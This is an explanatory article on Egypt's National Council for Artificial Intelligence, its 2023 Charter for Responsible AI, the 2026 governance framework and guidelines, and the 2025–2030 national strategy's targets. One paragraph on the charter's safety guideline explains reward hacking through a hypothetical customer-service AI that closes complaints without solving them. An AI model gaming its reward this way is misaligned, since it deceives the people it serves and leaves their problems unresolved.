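# Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence and the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI

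## The council, its members and its powers

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence writes the country's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and oversees its implementation. The minister of communications and information technology chairs the council, which Egypt's cabinet approved in November 2019. The council has since issued two national strategies, the second in January 2025. In April 2023 it also issued the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI, a set of non-binding guidelines. In January 2026 the cabinet extended the council's remit to quantum computing and other emerging technologies and lengthened its name to match.

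In 2016 only a handful of countries had a national AI initiative. By 2024 there were more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024). Egypt had no law specific to AI at the time of that count. Its government has relied on a coordinating council and on soft law, meaning published rules that carry no legal penalty. Egypt has also chaired AI working groups in the African Union and the Arab League, so its choices draw attention abroad. How far a government can steer AI in this way depends first on the council's powers.

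### Founding and duties

On 21 November 2019 the cabinet, under Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly, approved a draft resolution to set up the council. According to Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019), the council was to outline a national AI strategy, oversee it, work with regional and international bodies, and select AI applications for public services. A Prime Minister's decree legally established the council. Shehata, Kamel and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, a guide to technology law, identify it as Decree No 2889 of November 2019.

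Eleqtisade News, an Egyptian outlet, says the council was meant to coordinate the bodies concerned so that one strategy for the whole state would reflect all their priorities. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (from here on, the ministry) and the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research had already worked on AI plans in 2019.

The OECD's *National Council for AI*, a database entry last updated in April 2023, lists seven duties, which fall roughly into three kinds.

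| Duty | Kind |
|---|---|
| Outline the national AI strategy | Deciding |
| Identify national priorities for AI applications | Deciding |
| Identify applications that offer smart, safe and sustainable solutions | Deciding |
| Recommend policies on the technical, legal and economic framework for AI | Recommending |
| Recommend training programmes | Recommending |
| Review international protocols and agreements on AI | Recommending |
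| Set up follow-up mechanisms for the strategy | Monitoring |

A later list, in Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate*, has the same seven duties and an eighth, promoting regional and international cooperation, including the exchange of expertise and best practices. Of the original seven, the review of international agreements is the hardest to classify. The council may study an agreement and advise on it, but the wording gives it no authority to sign or ratify one. Its decisions also have limited force. When the council names healthcare a priority, it states where the government would like effort to go, but this doesn't require hospitals to buy anything or companies to withdraw anything.

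None of the eight duties gives the council power to license or inspect AI systems or to fine their operators. If a bank's lending software treated applicants unfairly, the council could recommend a rule against such software, but it could not demand the bank's records or order a change. Shehata and colleagues describe the mandate more generously, as including "ensuring ethical standards". That fairly describes an aim, but neither their list nor the eight duties includes a way to enforce it. The OECD classifies the council as a "coordination or advisory council / committee".

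The council could study and advise on AI regulation but had no power to make binding rules. Eleqtisade News reported on a meeting, chaired by then-minister Amr Talaat, at which the council discussed a possible AI law. The meeting took place after the charter's launch in April 2023 and before May 2024, when the first phase of the first strategy was due to end. The council looked closely at the European Commission's proposal, which sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk groups and set requirements for each.

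### Who sits on it and whom it answers to

The published accounts describe the council's members by type, without listing the ministries that hold seats, and they differ on the types. In 2019 Egypt Today reported that the council was made up of ministers and heads of agencies. The council's first strategy, the *National AI Strategy*, describes a broader membership that includes independent AI experts and representatives of all relevant government entities. The OECD's database entry lists only government representatives and a technical secretariat.

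Other accounts, including the OECD's 2024 review and Middle East AI News, count private-sector representatives among the council's members. The innovation portal Egypt Innovate lists government agencies, the private sector and academia.

According to the OECD's review, the permanent members invite outside experts to particular meetings, depending on the topic. This may explain the confusion, because some writers might count an engineer from a software company who attended as a guest as a member, and others might not. This is only a guess, and the decree's own list of members would be better evidence than any of these summaries. The difference matters because a company with a permanent seat has a regular say in policy on its own products, while a guest speaks only when asked. None of the accounts mentions a seat for civil-society groups, and the OECD recommended that Egypt involve such groups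 more in designing and carrying out the strategy.

The council's Technical Committee, a group of AI experts, produced the first strategy, building on the two ministries' 2019 work and on input from independent experts and private companies. The council was to supervise by setting performance indicators, tracking them and making adjustments. Much less is public about the secretariat. The OECD's entry gives "AI policy analysts" as an example of what a technical secretariat might contain, but it doesn't give a size or a name.

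Sources also disagree about the council's place in the state. Egypt Today writes that the council "follows the Cabinet", while Shehata and colleagues place it under the ministry and the OECD lists it as reporting to a ministry. Egypt Innovate's summary of the charter describes the reverse, with the ministry supervising government AI projects and periodically submitting a report on them to the council.

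Accounts of the council as a cabinet body and as a ministry body can be reconciled. A Prime Minister's decree created the council, which suggests that it is legally a cabinet body, but the ministry supplies the chair and much of the administrative machinery, which would make it look like a ministry body in practice. The presidency is also involved. In the foreword to the first strategy, President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi wrote that he had mandated the council to prepare a national plan.

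Whether the council speaks for the cabinet or belongs to the ministry affects its influence over the rest of government. A council that speaks for the cabinet can expect the health or agriculture ministry to follow its plans, while one that belongs to a single ministry has to persuade the others, which are that ministry's equals. The reporting arrangement is also awkward under any reading of the decree, because the ministry reports on government AI projects to a council chaired by its own minister.

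### What the OECD found in its 2024 review

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* is the most detailed outside assessment of these arrangements. It measures Egyptian policy against the OECD AI Principles, which were adopted in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Adherence is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Egypt adhered in March 2021, the first Arab or African country to do so.

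There are ten principles. Five concern the AI systems themselves and the people behind them:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, privacy and fairness.
- It should be transparent and explainable.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations that build or run it should be accountable for it.

The other five are recommendations to governments on research and development, the supply of data and computing power, the policy and regulatory environment, skills and changes in the labour market, and international cooperation. The OECD updated the principles in May 2024, but the review uses the 2019 version.

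The review was part of a three-year cooperation programme that Egypt and the OECD agreed in October 2021. OECD analysts interviewed people online during 2022 and on a visit to Egypt that November. They spoke with officials from several ministries, including those for justice, health, agriculture and water, and with academics, start-ups and technology suppliers such as Dell and Teradata. They then compared Egyptian policy with each of the ten principles and with practice elsewhere, and noted the gaps. The method has two weaknesses. The interviews were more than a year old when the review came out, although the analysts added later events such as the charter. The ministry, whose work was the main subject, also helped to arrange the study.

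That second weakness makes the critical findings more believable, because some of them rest on what Egyptian officials themselves told the OECD. The officials said that the strategy had had a budget since 2020, that most of it went to the ministry, and that there was no clear mandate for how other ministries and agencies should contribute to AI projects. The OECD added that the first strategy had no public dedicated budget, that the division of money between projects and across government needed to be more transparent, and that companies and researchers would benefit from more clarity about how to apply for funds. In the April 2023 database entry, the OECD had listed the council's estimated spending as "Don't know".

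The ministry's control of funding is consistent with how the council began. At the meeting where it approved the council, the cabinet also authorised the minister to sign agreements with Microsoft, Esri, VMware and Teradata, which the ministry would fund itself through the 2022/2023 budget year. Egypt Today did not connect those contracts with the council, but they show the ministry buying technology for the government with its own money. Another ministry seems to have little reason to put staff or funds into a joint AI project that it neither controls nor has instructions to support.

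The OECD therefore advised Egypt to add funding and action plans to its strategy, and to set targets, monitoring plans and timelines for reporting interim results. The first strategy had already made the council responsible for performance indicators, but the OECD evidently thought this duty had not yet produced a working system of public reporting. It did praise the way the ministry had brought other ministries and stakeholders together to design the first strategy.

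### The wider remit and the new chair

On 14 January 2026 the cabinet approved a new name for the council, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s cabinet approves state land disposal rules, expands AI council mandate*, the council's wider remit also covers biotechnology. The cabinet wanted regulatory and ethical frameworks for these technologies, and hoped the frameworks would support start-ups and make Egypt more competitive.

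"Regulatory frameworks" sounds stronger than any of the listed duties, but whether it gives the council more power depends on the legal text behind the announcement. A framework can be a binding regulation or a guidance document, and a council whose duty is to recommend policy can write guidance without any new power. The formal status of the change is also not quite clear. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, still lists the January decision as "under deliberation" and the 2019 decision as in force, although the council was publishing under the new name by March.

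The minister chairs the council. Middle East AI News' report on the January decision named Talaat as chair. By mid-March Raafat Hindy was minister and therefore chair, and he announced the results of the council's first meeting under the new mandate.

At that meeting, the council approved an executive plan for the second strategy with 56 sub-indicators to measure progress, Cairo Governorate reported. It also put Egypt's open data policy into effect and formed a temporary joint committee to improve access to data. The plan and its indicators partly provide the targets and monitoring that the OECD had asked for. In September 2026 the council approved a report on the strategy's achievements in the first half of the year, according to Al-Dostor's *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026). The council's monitoring duty was meant to produce interim reports of this kind.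 The report is still a form of self-assessment, because the applications before the council included several from the Applied Innovation Center, the ministry's own developer of government AI systems.

The government has also addressed the unclear division of labour. On 14 March 2026 the council released a guide to a national framework for AI governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies released Guide*. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* lists the roles: the council is the central policy hub, the ministry is the executive arm, the Software Engineering Competence Centre handles technical conformity, and sector regulators oversee compliance in their own fields. The council therefore still makes policy and leaves the checking of AI systems to other bodies.

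This arrangement addresses only part of the OECD's criticism. It gives each body a role in AI governance, but a ministry can know which regulator oversees its software and still not know what it must contribute to a joint project. Daily News Egypt's account of the January decision mentions no funding for the technologies added to the council's remit.

The September meeting also covered the president's instructions on how government bodies should use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The council discussed a policy on responsible use and a guide for public bodies that buy AI systems. Procurement could give the council's advice more force than its formal duties do, because the state can keep a product out of government use by not buying it, without needing a ban. But ministries would have to treat following the guide as a condition of purchase.

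The first large product of the council's wider remit is to be a national quantum computing strategy for 2027 to 2030, which the council reviewed in outline in September. According to Al-Dostor's summary of the outline, Egypt would train specialists, support research, widen access to the necessary infrastructure, speed up applications with national impact, and encourage joint work among universities, government and industry. The strategy is also meant to prepare the country for the risks of quantum technology. The summary does not include a budget or list the ministries that would have to carry out the strategy.

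## What the 2023 charter asks for and who enforces it

The council adopted the charter on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*. It announced the launch at its seventh meeting, according to Egypt Innovate's *Egypt launches responsible AI charter*. The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) is five pages long in English. In the introduction, the council says Egypt needed its own charter because most international guidelines on AI ethics are non-binding and "quite generic", so each country has to work out what they mean for its own officials, companies and researchers. The council drew on texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the European Union and others, and on guidelines from countries such as Singapore and Australia.

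### Two purposes and five principles

The charter has two stated purposes. The first is to be a "soft launch" that would lead citizens to "expect and demand the best from the use of AI" and lead everyone else to build ethical considerations into their plans. The Arabic version, the National Council for AI's *الميثاق المصري للذكاء الاصطناعي المسؤول* (2023), uses a phrase closer to "trial launch". The second purpose is to signal Egypt's readiness to investors and to the bodies that rank countries on AI, and to tell foreign developers what Egypt needs. The minister spoke openly about this second aim at the launch, and Business Today Egypt (2023) listed a better place in the readiness rankings among the charter's goals.

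The charter's existence may reassure an investor, but a citizen who demands better treatment needs someone who has to respond. Egypt rose 14 places to 51st of 195 countries in the 2025 edition of a government AI readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, with full marks for policy capacity, as Middle East AI News reported. The policy capacity score covers much more than one charter, so it is unclear how much the charter contributed to the rise.

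The charter has 13 general guidelines for everyone involved with AI and 16 implementation guidelines, mainly for those who develop, deploy or manage AI systems. The council tagged each guideline with the one principle it considered most relevant.

| Principle | General | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Security and safety | 1 | 4 | 5 |
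| Human-centredness | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Transparency and explainability | 2 | 1 | 3 |

No implementation guideline carries the human-centredness tag. The four general guidelines with that tag concern the well-being of citizens as the goal of government AI, the protection of jobs, military AI and support for start-ups. The tags are applied loosely, so this doesn't mean the council had no practical steps in mind for any of these. A guideline on giving scientists access to data has the accountability tag, and one on monitoring for data drift (a change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate) has the fairness tag. The impact assessment for government projects, also under accountability, includes questions about lost jobs and social effects. Much of the practical advice concerns project management: pilots, qualified teams, domain experts and supervision.

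### Rights, responsibility and safety

Under one general guideline, anyone using an AI system has a "fundamental right" to know that it is not a human being, for example when an automated call centre answers the phone. Under another, anyone adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

The charter gives the right to know to an "end-user" who interacts with a system, which can leave out people affected by the system's decisions. If a bank's software scores a loan application and a clerk phones the applicant with a refusal, the applicant has dealt only with a human being and may never learn that there was an automated decision to challenge. Even an applicant who finds out gets no deadline, no named complaints body and no remedy from the charter. AFTE, an Egyptian group that works on freedom of expression,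 argues in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) that Egypt's AI texts need concrete obligations on which people could base a claim for redress.

Under one of the charter's guidelines, responsibility for what an AI system does must always lie with "natural or legal persons", meaning people or organisations, and AI systems should not have legal personality. Otherwise, a company could blame a system that has no money to pay damages. AFTE reports that some experts want the law to treat machines that act autonomously in the physical world, such as self-driving cars, as legal actors. The charter rejects that approach, but the guideline doesn't divide responsibility among the people and organisations involved. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that fails, for example, the hospital, the seller and the developer are all legal persons who could be responsible.

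A related guideline, "Final Human Determination", puts humans in charge of decisions and lets them modify, stop or retire a system. The system's owner chooses who has that power. The guideline could mean only that someone must be able to switch the system off, or it could mean that a person must decide each case, which would rule out much automation. AFTE worries that human oversight could become a formality. An official who approves several hundred recommendations a day is formally the decision-maker but has little time to disagree with any of them.

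The first implementation guideline requires AI systems to be robust, secure and safe in normal use, in misuse and under adverse conditions. It follows the OECD's principle on the same subject almost word for word but adds "reward hacking". This term comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and it means that the system finds a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted. A customer-service system rewarded for each complaint it closes, for instance, may learn to close complaints without solving them. The charter doesn't define the term, and the Arabic version leaves it out. That is a pity, because this is one of the few places where the charter deals with a fault that arises in training, without a careless or malicious user.

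### Local data and local customs

The most demanding guideline applies to foreign companies that want to sell AI products in Egypt. They must follow the charter, train their models on lawfully obtained local data relevant to the Egyptian market, respect local customs and "religious and social traditions and norms", and test their products before introducing them.

This is reasonable and achievable for a product with one job. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays can train it on scans from Egyptian hospitals and test it on Egyptian patients. If the company can't do that, a hospital has good reason to hesitate before buying the software.

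The guideline is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which one developer sells worldwide for everything from translation to programming. It sets no minimum for local data. A model trained on a large part of the internet will have been trained on plenty of Egyptian text, so on a weak reading nearly every such model already complies. If "trained using local data" means enough data to work well for Egyptians, a developer could add Egyptian material in later training, but neither the developer nor the ministry would know how much was enough. The lawful-data condition may be even harder to meet, because another guideline requires the data owner's prior authorisation for any data outside the public domain, and a developer that has collected billions of web pages is unlikely to have asked each owner.

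A developer can use instructions or filters to adapt a model to one country's customs, without building a separate model. But the charter doesn't list the customs, and Egyptians don't all share the same ones. A Coptic Christian and a Muslim may want different answers to a question about marriage, and a company that tries to offend nobody might just block the subject.

The guideline also doesn't cover a common way for foreign models to reach the market. An Egyptian start-up that builds a chatbot on an American or Chinese model isn't a foreign company, and the model's developer may never have launched anything in Egypt. General-purpose models can therefore meet the guideline in its weakest form. A stricter version would need a threshold, a test and someone to run the test.

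### Seven questions for a courtroom transcript

The charter's most usable tool is a seven-question impact assessment that should come before every government AI project. The project may go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its costs when compared with doing the job without AI.

Court minutes are a good way to illustrate the charter, which has no worked example of its own. Al-Dostor reports that the ministry's Applied Innovation Center has built a platform called Bel-Masry ("in Egyptian"), which includes a speech-to-text engine. A court might want to use such an engine to produce the minutes of its hearings.

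1. **What is the problem, and is AI the best way to solve it?** If clerks write too slowly, audio recordings and more typists might also solve the problem. The court would have to compare the cost and reliability of each.
2. **Is there enough good data?** The developers need recordings of real hearings with accurate transcripts. Clean studio speech is a poor substitute for a crowded room where a lawyer speaks formal Arabic, a witness answers in dialect and two people interrupt.
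3. **Is the underlying process sound?** If the minutes are now a clerk's summary, a word-for-word transcript is a different document. The court must decide which of them counts on appeal and who corrects mistakes.
4. **What is the financial impact, including lost jobs?** The bill includes microphones, computing and human checking. The court should also work out what happens to its clerks.
5. **What is the social impact?** Faster minutes could shorten delays, while a wrong word could damage someone's case.
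6. **What is the environmental impact?** This is mostly electricity, and a small speech model would use less than a large one.
7. **Is the data diverse enough?** An engine trained mostly on Cairo speech may do worse with a farmer from Upper Egypt or a witness whose first language is Nubian.

The questions are good ones, and the third would probably stop some bad projects by itself. What they lack is a standard for the answers. Take accuracy. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

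word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the engine gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it inserts, and N the number of words actually spoken. At a 5% error rate, a 10,000-word hearing would produce about 500 errors. Developers can also count errors by letter. If each error were one wrong letter in a five-letter word, the same transcript would be 95% accurate by words and 99% by letters, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

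Some errors are also more serious than others. Egyptian Arabic usually negates a verb by adding a short sound before and after it. For example, *shuft* means "I saw" and *ma-shuftish* means "I did not see". An engine that dropped those two sounds would reverse the testimony, but this would count as only one error. An average also hides differences between groups of speakers. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 3% for speakers from Cairo and 15% for a smaller group from the south. The charter's seventh question would lead a careful assessor to look for this gap, but an assessor could also answer "yes, diverse" without checking.

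Other guidelines would help, including one that recommends a pilot with success criteria set in advance and one that calls for extra measures in sensitive applications. A court could, for instance, keep the audio and let either side ask for a correction. But whoever approves the project has to decide which safeguards are enough.

### Who does the checking

The charter provides no inspector for private companies' systems. It leaves certification to the regulators in each field and says that existing laws, such as those on consumer and data protection, apply to AI. Shehata, El-Naggar and Rabea (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide by Egyptian lawyers, described the charter as "preliminary guidance" and noted that the council had issued no official AI-specific regulations. Several guidelines use the word "must", but a company faces no penalty for ignoring them.

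The communications ministry supervises government projects and reports on them to the council. In the English version, the last guideline also has the ministry commission these projects and make sure that they comply with the charter. In the Arabic version, the ministry supervises the projects but doesn't commission them, so the health ministry, for example, could order its own system and have the communications ministry check it.

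Giving the ministry this role has practical reasons behind it. The charter lists nine kinds of specialist needed for an AI project, including system architects, cybersecurity experts and data scientists. Few ministries could assemble such a team, and the OECD found that Egypt struggles to keep skilled staff, who leave for better prospects abroad. A ministry buying its first AI system may have nobody able to check the seller's claims. A single supervisor can also notice when two ministries are paying for the same thing, and can reuse parts across projects. The charter expects government projects to share components from a National AI Platform once it is complete.

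The ministry also builds AI systems. The OECD's review describes its Applied Innovation Center as the body seen as the main implementer of the first strategy. If the court in the example used the centre's engine, the ministry would have to judge whether typists might do the job better than its own product, and then report to a council that its own minister chairs. Other ministers on the council could challenge the report, which is some protection. But the charter doesn't say what the reports must contain, or require anyone to publish them or the impact assessments.

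The shortage of experts is a good reason for the ministry to advise the rest of government and check what outside companies sell, but a much weaker one for it to assess its own centre's work. A few university researchers and a judge could review the court project without Egypt having to train a second group of engineers.

### The promised reviews

The council expected to review the charter every year and to hold a public consultation before each revision. The minister also promised an annual review at the launch. By July 2026 three reviews would have been due, but AFTE was still citing version 1.0, dated 2023, from the council's website. The council may have reviewed the charter without changing it.

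AFTE wrote that no information was available about consultations on the charter or about who took part in them. AFTE follows the subject closely, so if a public consultation took place, it was not well publicised. AFTE did find extensive consultations on AI more generally, with companies, technical experts, government institutions and international initiatives, but without parliament or civil society. (AFTE gives the interval between reviews of the charter as two years, but it is one year in both language versions.)

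The ministry and UNESCO invited stakeholders to discuss an assessment of Egypt's readiness for AI, in sessions on law, culture and society, research and infrastructure, and the economy, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*. With that experience, the ministry could have held a similar consultation on the charter.

### The texts of 2026

The council published new documents instead of a second version of the charter. In February 2026, the lawyer who led the work on the UNESCO readiness report still saw a need for a comprehensive governance framework and an ethical framework (Farahat, 2026, *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*). Three texts that appeared in March addressed part of this need.

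The first was the guide to the national governance framework, which sorts AI systems into four tiers. The first tier covers prohibited systems, and the second covers high-risk ones, such as those in critical infrastructure and biometrics. The third covers chatbots and deepfakes, which have transparency and labelling duties, and the fourth covers ordinary software tools, which have a voluntary code. High-risk systems need a "dual check", which the OECD's database entry for the *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes as an ethical impact assessment plus a technical audit. According to Middle East AI News, the checks start before deployment and continue afterwards. The tiers go further than the charter, which mentions "sensitive or mission-critical" applications without sorting them.

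The National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI followed on 14 March. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence prepared them, and they cover institutional governance, the life cycle of AI systems, stakeholder engagement, and society and sustainability. They apply to government, companies and individuals, from a system's design to its retirement. According to CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI*, the framework defines what to regulate, and the guidelines add methods, metrics and compliance checklists for developers and compliance officers. In the court example, the charter's seven questions lack such metrics. The guidelines also include self-assessments meant to prepare institutions for later regulation.

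The third text deals with generative AI. The OECD's entry for *Egypt's National Generative AI Guidelines* (2026) lists misinformation, deepfakes, invented facts, bias and privacy among the risks, with specific guidance for education, public information and synthetic media. AFTE objects that the guidelines favour "white box" tools, whose workings people can inspect, while Egypt's plans rely on neural networks, whose workings even their developers can't easily follow. The charter has a similar problem because it recommends "white box/non-proprietary" technology for government projects, treating the two terms as equivalent. They differ because anyone may download and run an open model with billions of parameters and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

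None of the three is binding. The OECD's entries, which Egypt's national contact point submitted, mark all of them "non-binding", including *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026). That label seems inconsistent with a tier of "prohibited" systems and a "mandatory" dual check. Middle East AI News expected enforcement measures to follow because the texts have links to existing law. They may, particularly if parliament passes an AI law, but until a law or a regulator adopts the tiers, the framework sets no penalty for a company that puts a prohibited system on the market.

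In September 2026, the council considered the procurement guide, the generative AI policy and an Egyptian charter on responsible AI for children. Al-Dostor says the council discussed or reviewed all three, and uses "approved" only for the progress report on the second strategy. Of the three, the procurement guide could matter most for the 2023 charter. If a ministry wrote the seven questions into its contracts, a supplier would have to answer them to get paid, and the court in the example could require separate error rates for each dialect.

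The children's charter fills a gap, since the 2023 text mentions children just once, in a list of vulnerable groups. The Egyptian Gazette reported that the council had planned guidelines on AI applications aimed at children as part of its 2026 governance work. The document the council reviewed in September is broader, a national framework for AI systems that affect children, whether or not children are the intended users. It is meant to limit harmful content, exploitation, bias and invasions of privacy, and to encourage the use of AI for learning, creativity and inclusion.

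The government is also considering a national platform that would use AI to detect online risks to children and assess whether social media companies comply with child-protection requirements, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt Considers AI Platform to Detect Online Risks to Children*. As a government AI project, the platform should have an impact assessment first under the 2023 charter, with the ministry as supervisor.

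## The second national strategy, 2025 to 2030

The charter covers how people should build and use AI systems, while the national strategy covers which systems Egypt wants and what it needs to build them. The council's first strategy dates from 2021 and its second from January 2025. In the second strategy's English version, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the council says it wrote a new edition because large AI models arrived at the end of 2022. These include the large language models behind today's chatbots.

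### From four pillars to six

The first strategy had four pillars: AI for government, AI for development, capacity building and international activities. Governance, data, infrastructure and the "ecosystem" of companies and universities were "enablers" that supported the pillars. The second strategy made all four enablers pillars.

| Pillar in the second strategy | Initiatives | Place in the first strategy |
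|---|---|---|
| Governance | 2: a national regulatory system; global and regional dialogues | Enabler, plus the international pillar |
| Technology | 3: national foundation models; research funding and facilities; AI patents | The government and development pillars |
| Data | 4: governance standards; Arabic datasets; open data and data exchange; privacy and security | Enabler |
| Infrastructure | 4: data centres; cloud computing; 5G and fibre; energy use | Enabler |
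| Ecosystem | 4: investment; links between industry and universities; start-ups; public awareness | Enabler |
| Talent | 4: senior experts; academic alliances; new courses; certification | Capacity building |

The second strategy is organized around what an AI industry needs, whereas the first was organized by purpose. The new structure suits a country that wants to produce AI as well as buy it, but it makes the role of other ministries less obvious. Agriculture and healthcare each had a section in the first strategy, but the second lists them among possible uses under the technology pillar.

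The council's membership has a similar gap. According to Legal 500, a legal directory with a 2026 guide to Egyptian AI law, the decree that restructured the council in January 2026 gives seats to the ministries of defence, interior, planning, higher education and foreign affairs. The General Intelligence Service, the Administrative Control Authority and three appointed experts also have seats. The ministries of health, agriculture and justice are not on the list, although the strategy has plans for all three fields. (The planning ministry's own strategy work with the OECD is separate from the council's.)

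The most ambitious technical project is a national language model for Arabic. The implementation plan calls for fine-tuning large language models for particular sectors, which means training existing models further on smaller sets of examples, rather than building a new model from scratch. It also calls for a new department in the Applied Innovation Center, computing equipment and local datasets.

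Starting from an existing model is a sensible choice. AFTE cites estimates of $41 million to $191 million for training widely used models, and the high-performance computer Egypt set up under the first strategy had 68 graphics processors, far too few to train a leading model. But if the centre starts from a foreign model, it will depend on that model. It will inherit the model's weaknesses as well as its abilities, and may have to repeat the work when a better one comes out.

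The first strategy's remarks on more capable AI are outdated. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence wrote then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any task a human can, "remains the subject of science-fiction films" and that no current path led to it. It classed every existing system as narrow AI, able to do one task. The language models at the centre of the second strategy don't fit that class, because a single model can translate, write programs and summarise court files.

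The council dropped the remark about films from the second strategy, which discusses bias, privacy, misuse, data breaches and lost jobs, but not AGI or systems that escape human control. The closest it comes is asking the planned centre for responsible AI to write guidelines on classifying the risks of AI systems. The AI law may still classify systems by capability. A 2024 study by the Information and Decision Support Center, the cabinet's think tank, recommended sorting them partly by "capability tier", and Legal 500 expects the draft law to draw on the study.

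### The targets and their sources

The OECD had advised Egypt to set targets, and the second strategy has many. The council gave sources for most of them.

The first goal is for the information and communications technology (ICT) sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP by 2030, but the chapter on monitoring gives 7.7% as the contribution of AI. These quantities differ because the ICT sector includes phone companies that would exist without AI, while AI's contribution would include the extra output of a farm or factory that uses it. The footnote cites a study by the consultancy PwC of AI's economic impact in the Middle East, so the monitoring chapter's version is probably correct.

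Even so, the target is weak because it is practically the same forecast that the council had called conservative four years earlier. In the first strategy, the council quoted PwC's forecast for Egypt as around 7.5% and wrote that finding ways to increase it should be a main objective.

The starting point for the target of 30,000 AI specialists is unclear. The council describes the target as a doubling, which implies that Egypt has about 15,000 specialists now, but its notes on the targets give the current number as 1,401, which would require a 21-fold increase. The two figures may count different groups, since the larger figure could include people in related fields.

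According to the same notes, the council derived the target by scaling Austria's 318 specialists and Germany's 4,917 to Egypt's population. That calculation doesn't produce the target either. Egypt has about 110 million people, so it would need roughly 4,000 specialists to match Austria's rate and a little over 6,000 to match Germany's. The council expects the rest to come from the industry's growth to more than 250 AI companies. With 250 companies, each would have to employ over 100 specialists, which is a lot for a start-up.

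For its target of 250 companies, the council used Austria (195) and Ireland (221) as benchmarks, this time without adjusting for population. Reaching 250 would put Egypt level with countries in the top 20, but Egypt has about twelve times as many people as Austria. The company target is therefore much easier to meet than the one for specialists, and the council relies on meeting it to reach the specialist target.

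The arithmetic for the national AI fund is also wrong. The council wants a fund of $430 million to $860 million, on the grounds that countries trying to catch up in AI spend 0.1% to 0.15% of GDP on it. If $430 million is 0.1% of GDP, then 0.15% is $645 million, and $860 million is 0.2%. The council also doesn't specify whether the money is for one year or the whole period. If it is for five years, the lower figure is only $86 million a year. This is a serious omission, since the previous strategy had no public budget.

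Two other goals are too vague to measure. One gives a figure of 26% for workers from "a marginal population" whom AI tools would help, which could mean either that 26% of all workers are marginal and would benefit, or that 26% of marginal workers would. The other is that 36% of the public will have access to AI products within five years, but in the monitoring chapter this becomes 36% who "acknowledge AI development", which is a different measure because people can have heard of AI without having access to it.

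The research goal, to double AI publications to 6,000 a year, is clearer. AFTE criticizes most of the strategy but approves of this goal because universities can publish more papers sooner than ministries can change their services. However, paper counts are easy to inflate, and the target includes no standard for quality.

### Scores and rankings

The council plans to measure overall progress with 89 indicators, which it calls the Capacity Assessment Framework. It broke four indices, from the OECD, Stanford University, Oxford Insights and the media company Tortoise, into indicators and sorted those that applied to Egypt under the six pillars. The indicators range from GPU servers and patents to how easy it is to get a visa. The framework has five levels of maturity, from "initial" to "optimized", and gives each country a total score out of 100. The council promised to assess Egypt at least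 once a year.

It also set targets for Egypt's rank in Tortoise's Global AI Index. Egypt started at 52nd, a rank the council dates to 2023 in one chapter and 2024 in another. The table lists the council's preliminary scores beside the 2024 ranks, with the plans for Egypt below.

| Country | Council's score | Global AI Index rank |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89.1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 86.1 | 6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 63.6 | 14 |
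| United Arab Emirates | 56.9 | 20 |
| Brazil | 47.2 | 30 |
| Egypt | 43.6 | 52 |
| Egypt, planned after one year | 55.1 | 45 |
| Egypt, planned after three years | 68.4 | 32 |
| Egypt, planned after five years | 81.7 | 20 |

The planned scores and ranks don't fit together. After one year Egypt would score almost as much as the Emirates, which ranked 20th, yet Egypt would rank 45th. After three years it would outscore Saudi Arabia, which ranked 14th, and still be 32nd. Other countries will improve too, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 25 places in a single year. The council's score may give more credit for things a government can do quickly, such as adopting a policy. If so, Egypt could do well on its own scale without catching up much with anyone. (The timetable also has four initiatives in the first stage and eight in each of the next two, which makes 20, not 21.)

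The target of 45th place on Tortoise's index was for early 2026. That index compares the AI capacity of whole countries, using data such as the number of companies and specialists. Egypt's rise on Oxford Insights' readiness index can't show whether the country met the target, because that index measures how prepared governments are to use AI. A government can improve its readiness with a good policy document, which isn't enough to produce 250 companies. Egypt ranked 111th on the readiness index in 2019, 62nd in 2023, 65th in 2024 and 51st in 2025.

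### The centre, the law and the regulator

Under the governance pillar, the council promised a centre for responsible AI, detailed guidelines for the charter, an AI law with bylaws, and a regulator. The guidelines came out in March 2026.

The centre's status is unclear. Digital Policy Alert credits an Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence with preparing those guidelines, so some such body is already operating. Legal 500 still treats the centre as a plan and expects it to become the dedicated enforcement body once the AI law defines its powers. The English text of the strategy gives the centre the tasks of writing frameworks and risk guidelines, training officials and companies, and building partnerships, but no enforcement role.

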